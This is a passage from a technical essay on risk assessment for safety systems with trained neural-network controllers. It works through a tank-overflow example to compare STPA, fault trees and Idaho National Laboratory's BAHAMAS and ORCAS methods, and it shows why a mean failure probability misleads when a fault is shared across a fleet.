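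Some desirable behaviour, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, is only a "soft" constraint, which developers use to train the network but the filter does not enforce. If the reward misrepresented one of these constraints, only the safety pilot could correct the result, so Hobbs and colleagues require that the pilot know the filter gives no protection here. A list of component failures would not have included this gap.

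Neither study applied a second method to the same system, so the number of hazards the analysts missed is unknown. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards.

### From unsafe control actions to fault-tree events

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have connected STPA to fault trees for digital equipment in nuclear plants. Their hazard analysis, RESHA (redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis), changes how analysts draw the control structure. An ordinary STPA diagram would show the tank's three channels as one controller and leave redundancy for later. In RESHA, the analyst draws every redundant part from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues describe seven steps:

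1. Collect drawings and other information about the system.
2. Build a fault tree of hardware failures.
3. Draw the control structure, layer by layer, and identify unsafe control actions.
4. Add those that could cause the top event to the tree as software failures.
5. Add a common-cause event for each group of identical components.
6. Find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident.
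7. Trace what could cause the most critical events, and remove those causes.

For the tank, the overflow tree includes a withheld stop signal but not one given too early. In step 5, the engineers add the event "all three networks withhold the stop signal", and in step 6 they find that this event causes an overflow by itself, whereas random failures cause one only if they occur in two channels at once. The engineers therefore know which event deserves attention before estimating any probabilities.

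Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a reactor's trip system, which shuts the reactor down and has four redundant divisions. They estimated that software would disable one type of processor in all four divisions with a probability of about 8.5 in a million. Their estimate for the whole trip system failing is lower, about 1.3 in a million, so their fault tree must require another failure too. Most of that lower probability comes from control rods jamming mechanically. They conclude that common-cause software failures hardly matter in this design, but that conclusion depends on how they estimated the software probabilities.

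### Estimating defects from human error

Those probabilities come from BAHAMAS (Bayesian and human-reliability-analysis-aided method for the reliability analysis of software), which Idaho developed for software with little or no test data. The method assumes that software failures begin as human errors during development.

In Shorthill and colleagues' procedure, an analyst lists the development tasks in each phase of the project and estimates the chance of a mistake in each task. The analyst then grades the reviews that could have caught the mistake, based on how many there were and which conditions they covered. A Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with probabilities attached, combines these estimates and grades into the probability of a particular unsafe control action.

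The starting assumption suits specification faults, since forgetting about density is a human error. Credit for reviews is harder to justify, because reviewers may share the engineer's misconception. Suppose an engineer has a 10% chance of writing the tank's limit as a gauge reading without allowing for temperature, and each review catches half of such mistakes. Two independent reviews reduce the chance that the mistake remains to 2.5%. If both reviewers trust the gauge as the engineer did, the chance stays at 10%.

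A human-error estimate also concerns whether a fault exists. To convert this to a pfd, the analyst needs to know how often the fault's trigger occurs. At the tank, that depends on how often the plant handles hot water, which the analyst can't learn by studying the programmers.

### Estimating defects from test reports

Idaho's other method, ORCAS, is for software that testers have already examined. It uses orthogonal defect classification, a scheme that sorts defects into classes according to how programmers repaired them. For each type of unsafe control action,

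P(unsafe control action) = Σ P(unsafe control action | defect class) × P(defect class).

The first factor comes from past projects and the second from tests of the new software. The "function" class is the closest to specification faults and covers missing or wrong capabilities that require a formal design change to fix. The table shows how Shorthill and colleagues divide function defects among the four types of unsafe control action.

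| Who sorted the reports, and which reports | Withheld | Given when unsafe | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, original table | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Researchers, for comparison with the program | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Language program, three databases | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Language program, OpenPilot | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 |

The three databases (MongoDB, Cassandra and HBase) supplied 4,096 defect reports, of which 543 concern function defects. OpenPilot, an open-source program that drives cars, supplied 107 reports, of which only 14 concern function defects. OpenPilot's row adds up to 0.72 instead of 1, perhaps because the language program could not place every report. The counts are also inconsistent, because Shorthill and colleagues list 562 function defects among the withheld actions alone, which is more function defects than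 their whole data set contains.

Even without these problems, the rows differ too much to use in a risk calculation. The share of function defects that lead to an action being given when it is unsafe ranges from 14% to 52%. The original table gives an uncertainty of 291% for its figure on wrong duration.

These data transfer poorly to a trained controller. In the 2022 paper, Chen and colleagues assume that the link between defect classes and unsafe control actions is the same for all kinds of software, and say that this assumption needs more evidence. OpenPilot is the closest of the four programs to a learned controller, and its row looks quite different from the row for the databases.

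The classes also fit badly, because they depend on repairs to code. If the tank's developers add a thermometer and a temperature correction, they have repaired a function defect. If they only lower the limit from 8.0 m to 7.6 m, the same fault would probably fall into the class for wrongly assigned values. If they retrain the network, there is no changed line of code to classify. Adelard points out that updating an AI component changes its behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly, so developers cannot treat retraining as the removal of one defect.

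An analyst who applied the database row to the tank's hot-fill fault would multiply its true pfd of 0.0005 by 0.34 and get 0.00017 for a withheld stop signal. The correct figure is 0.0005, because a hot fill always leads to a withheld signal. An analyst who has identified the fault can see this directly and doesn't need the table.

The second factor in the formula can hide specification faults altogether. Chen and colleagues tried ORCAS on a pressure and temperature sensor for drones. In 10,687 tests, the sensor's developers had found eight defects: six missing checks and two faulty algorithms. None was a function defect, so that class contributed nothing to the result. Yet only five of the ten main requirements had tests aimed at them, and one had no tests. A tank team that tests against the gauge would also find no function defects and would enter zero for that class.

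The sensor's estimated failure probability, about 0.0006 per hour, also depends on the assumption that each test represents one hour of effort. If each test represented one minute, the estimate would be 60 times higher. Chen and colleagues recognise that incomplete testing may have left hidden defects, and they treat the coverage of requirements as separate evidence. That evidence is more useful than the estimate because it can be used to identify untested requirements.

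For a learned controller, then, the structure of Idaho's workflow is worth keeping, but its defect tables are not a sound source of probabilities.

### The tank's full fault tree

Suppose an assessor has thought of hot water but cannot tell from the gauge's manual whether the electronics correct for temperature. She gives a 10% chance to the possibility that they do not. She also knows that some newly trained networks stop slow fills of cold water too late. Slow fills are 1% of the total, and tests have reduced her belief that this network has the fault to 0.1%. Her tree is:

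- **The tank overflows on a demand** if any of these happens:
  - *Specification fault:* the electronics assume cold water, AND the fill is hotter than about 74 °C.
  - *Learning fault:* the network stops slow fills too late, AND the fill is a slow one.
  - *Random failure:* channels 1 and 2 both fail, OR channels 1 and 3 both fail, OR channels 2 and 3 both fail.

The majority vote appears only in the random branch. The specification fault and the learning fault each defeat all three channels together, so neither should receive the partial credit it would get under Idaho's common-cause model. If the developers had formally verified the network, the doubts that remain after a proof could help the assessor set her two beliefs.

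| Branch | Belief that the fault exists | Chance of the trigger on a demand | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification fault | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Learning fault | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Random failure | Does not apply | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| **Total** | | | **0.000063** |

The total falls within the SIL 4 band, but none of the tank's possible pfds is close to it. The pfd is 0.000003 if neither fault exists, about 0.0005 if only the specification fault exists, and about 0.01 if only the learning fault exists. The mean correctly summarises the assessor's beliefs about the next fill, but it does not show the 10% chance that the tank fails to reach SIL 4.

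### Why the mean is not enough

A standard fault-tree calculation treats every basic event as something that may or may not happen on each demand. This is true of hot fills but not of the existence of a fault, because the electronics either correct for temperature on every fill or never do. The difference matters when the analyst considers more than one fill.

Suppose 40 plants install the same controller with the same gauge, and together they fill their tanks 2,000 times in a year. Consider only the specification fault. If it exists, the expected number of overflows is 2,000 × 0.0005, or 1. The chance of no overflow is then about 1/e (37%), and the chance of exactly one is about the same. The assessor believes in the fault at 10%, so

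chance of two or more overflows ≈ 0.1 × (1 − 2/e) ≈ 0.026.

An analyst who carries forward only the mean of 0.00005 will treat it as an independent failure rate for every fill. The expected number of overflows is then 2,000 × 0.00005, or 0.1, and

chance of two or more overflows ≈ 1 − 1.1 × exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.005.

| Overflows in 2,000 fills | One shared fault, believed at 10% | Independent rate equal to the mean |
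|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| At least one | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| At least two | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| Expected number | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both calculations give the same average number of overflows, but using the mean as a rate overstates the chance of a single overflow. It also understates the chance of two overflows by a factor of more than five, and of three by a factor of about 50.

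The algebra is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of diverse programs, except that the average is over the assessor's beliefs instead of over demands. The chance that two particular fills both overflow is 0.1 × 0.0005², or 2.5 in a hundred million. Squaring the mean overflow probability gives a tenth of that.

In a larger fleet, the mean and the assessor's full beliefs lead to very different forecasts. If 3,000 plants each fill once a week, using the mean gives about eight overflows a year from this fault. The assessor's actual beliefs imply a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 78. An insurer who set aside money for eight would have set aside either too much or far too little.

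An accident at one plant is also evidence about the others if they share the fault. After one overflow on a hot fill, the assessor would know that the electronics do not correct for temperature, and she would raise her pfd for this fault tenfold, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, at every plant with the same gauge. If she had modelled each fill as an independent event with a known rate, the overflow would not have changed her pfd.

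Analysts can avoid the error by calculating the result for the whole fleet with the fault and without it, then weighting the two results by how likely they think each case is. In a simulation, they should decide once per simulated history whether the fault exists and keep that decision for every plant and every fill, because drawing it again for each fill would reproduce the error.

### The case against numbers

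The obvious danger is false precision. Zhang and colleagues say that BAHAMAS gives a rough estimate of software failure probabilities, yet they report a probability of 0.0001554 for one processor. The tank's total of 0.000063 deserves no more trust, because most of it comes from the 10% belief, a judgement that another assessor might put at 1% or 50%.

A more serious objection is that the tree contains only the faults somebody has thought of. Before the assessor thought of hot water, her total would have been 0.000013, about a fifth of its later value. An analyst who had searched less would have reported a lower risk for the same plant.

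According to Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator, failures of an AI component are systematic in principle, but treating them as random is more practical because nobody can precisely characterise the inputs that lead to them. However, many established techniques for random failures rely on tracing how a component's failure affects the system, which Adelard considers infeasible for complex AI models. Adelard also warns that a model's "confidence value" is not a probability and should not be used in reliability calculations. That warning would apply to DARE's nearness scores if an analyst put them into a fault tree.

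Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, as an STPA does. The tank's analyst can then trace a withheld stop signal to a flood without knowing what happens inside the network, but this analysis does not give the probability that the signal will be withheld.

Some analysts in the nuclear industry manage software risk without calculating a failure probability. Chen and colleagues describe a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, in which analysts set a target for reducing the risk of each unsafe control action and experts score the measures meant to achieve it. This avoids false precision, but Chen and colleagues object that the improvement in reliability is hard to quantify. Engineers who can afford only one improvement would still have to compare the options.

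### The case for numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues for estimates in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data. Assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each band so that others can challenge them, and leave a buffer for unforeseeable risks.

Wisakanto and colleagues think ordinary fault trees can be insufficient for general-purpose AI. Engineers cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a general-purpose system may change or find new ways to fail. The tank's fault tree does not require breaking the network into parts, because it describes faults in the network's commands rather than in its neurons. A frozen controller for a single task also largely avoids the problem of changing or finding new ways to fail.

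Bands are often sufficient to rank designs. The table shows the mean number of overflows per million fills for three levels of belief that the specification fault exists, assuming that the float switch fails on 1 demand in 100 whatever the cause of the high water.

| Design | Belief of 1% | Belief of 10% | Belief of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 18 | 63 | 263 |
| Channels fail at random a tenth as often | 15 | 60 | 260 |
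| Learning fault ruled out | 8 | 53 | 253 |
| Gauge certain to correct for temperature | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Float switch added | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The float switch is the best choice in every column, and more reliable channels make little difference in any of them. Assessors who disagree by a factor of 50 about the specification fault should therefore still agree on what to buy. Their disagreement affects only the choice between correcting the gauge and ruling out the learning fault. Correcting the gauge is better if the belief is above 2%, so assessors who agree that it is need not settle on a figure.

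The same analysis is much weaker support for a claim that the tank meets a limit. SIL 4 allows up to 100 failures per million demands. The tank as built meets this limit on average only if the belief is less than about 17%. An applicant who wanted approval could choose 10%, and nobody could prove that choice wrong.

The tree can include a branch for specification faults that nobody has identified. Suppose the assessor assigns it between 10 and 1,000 overflows per million fills. This range is a guess, and its upper end far exceeds everything else in the tree, but leaving the branch out amounts to entering zero, which is a less plausible guess. With the branch included, she can no longer claim that the tank meets SIL 4. She can still recommend the float switch, unless she has reason to think the unknown faults would defeat it too.

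Most of the assessor's estimate depends on whether the gauge corrects for temperature, so that uncertainty is worth removing. She could do this by putting the gauge at a known depth in heated water and comparing its reading with that depth.
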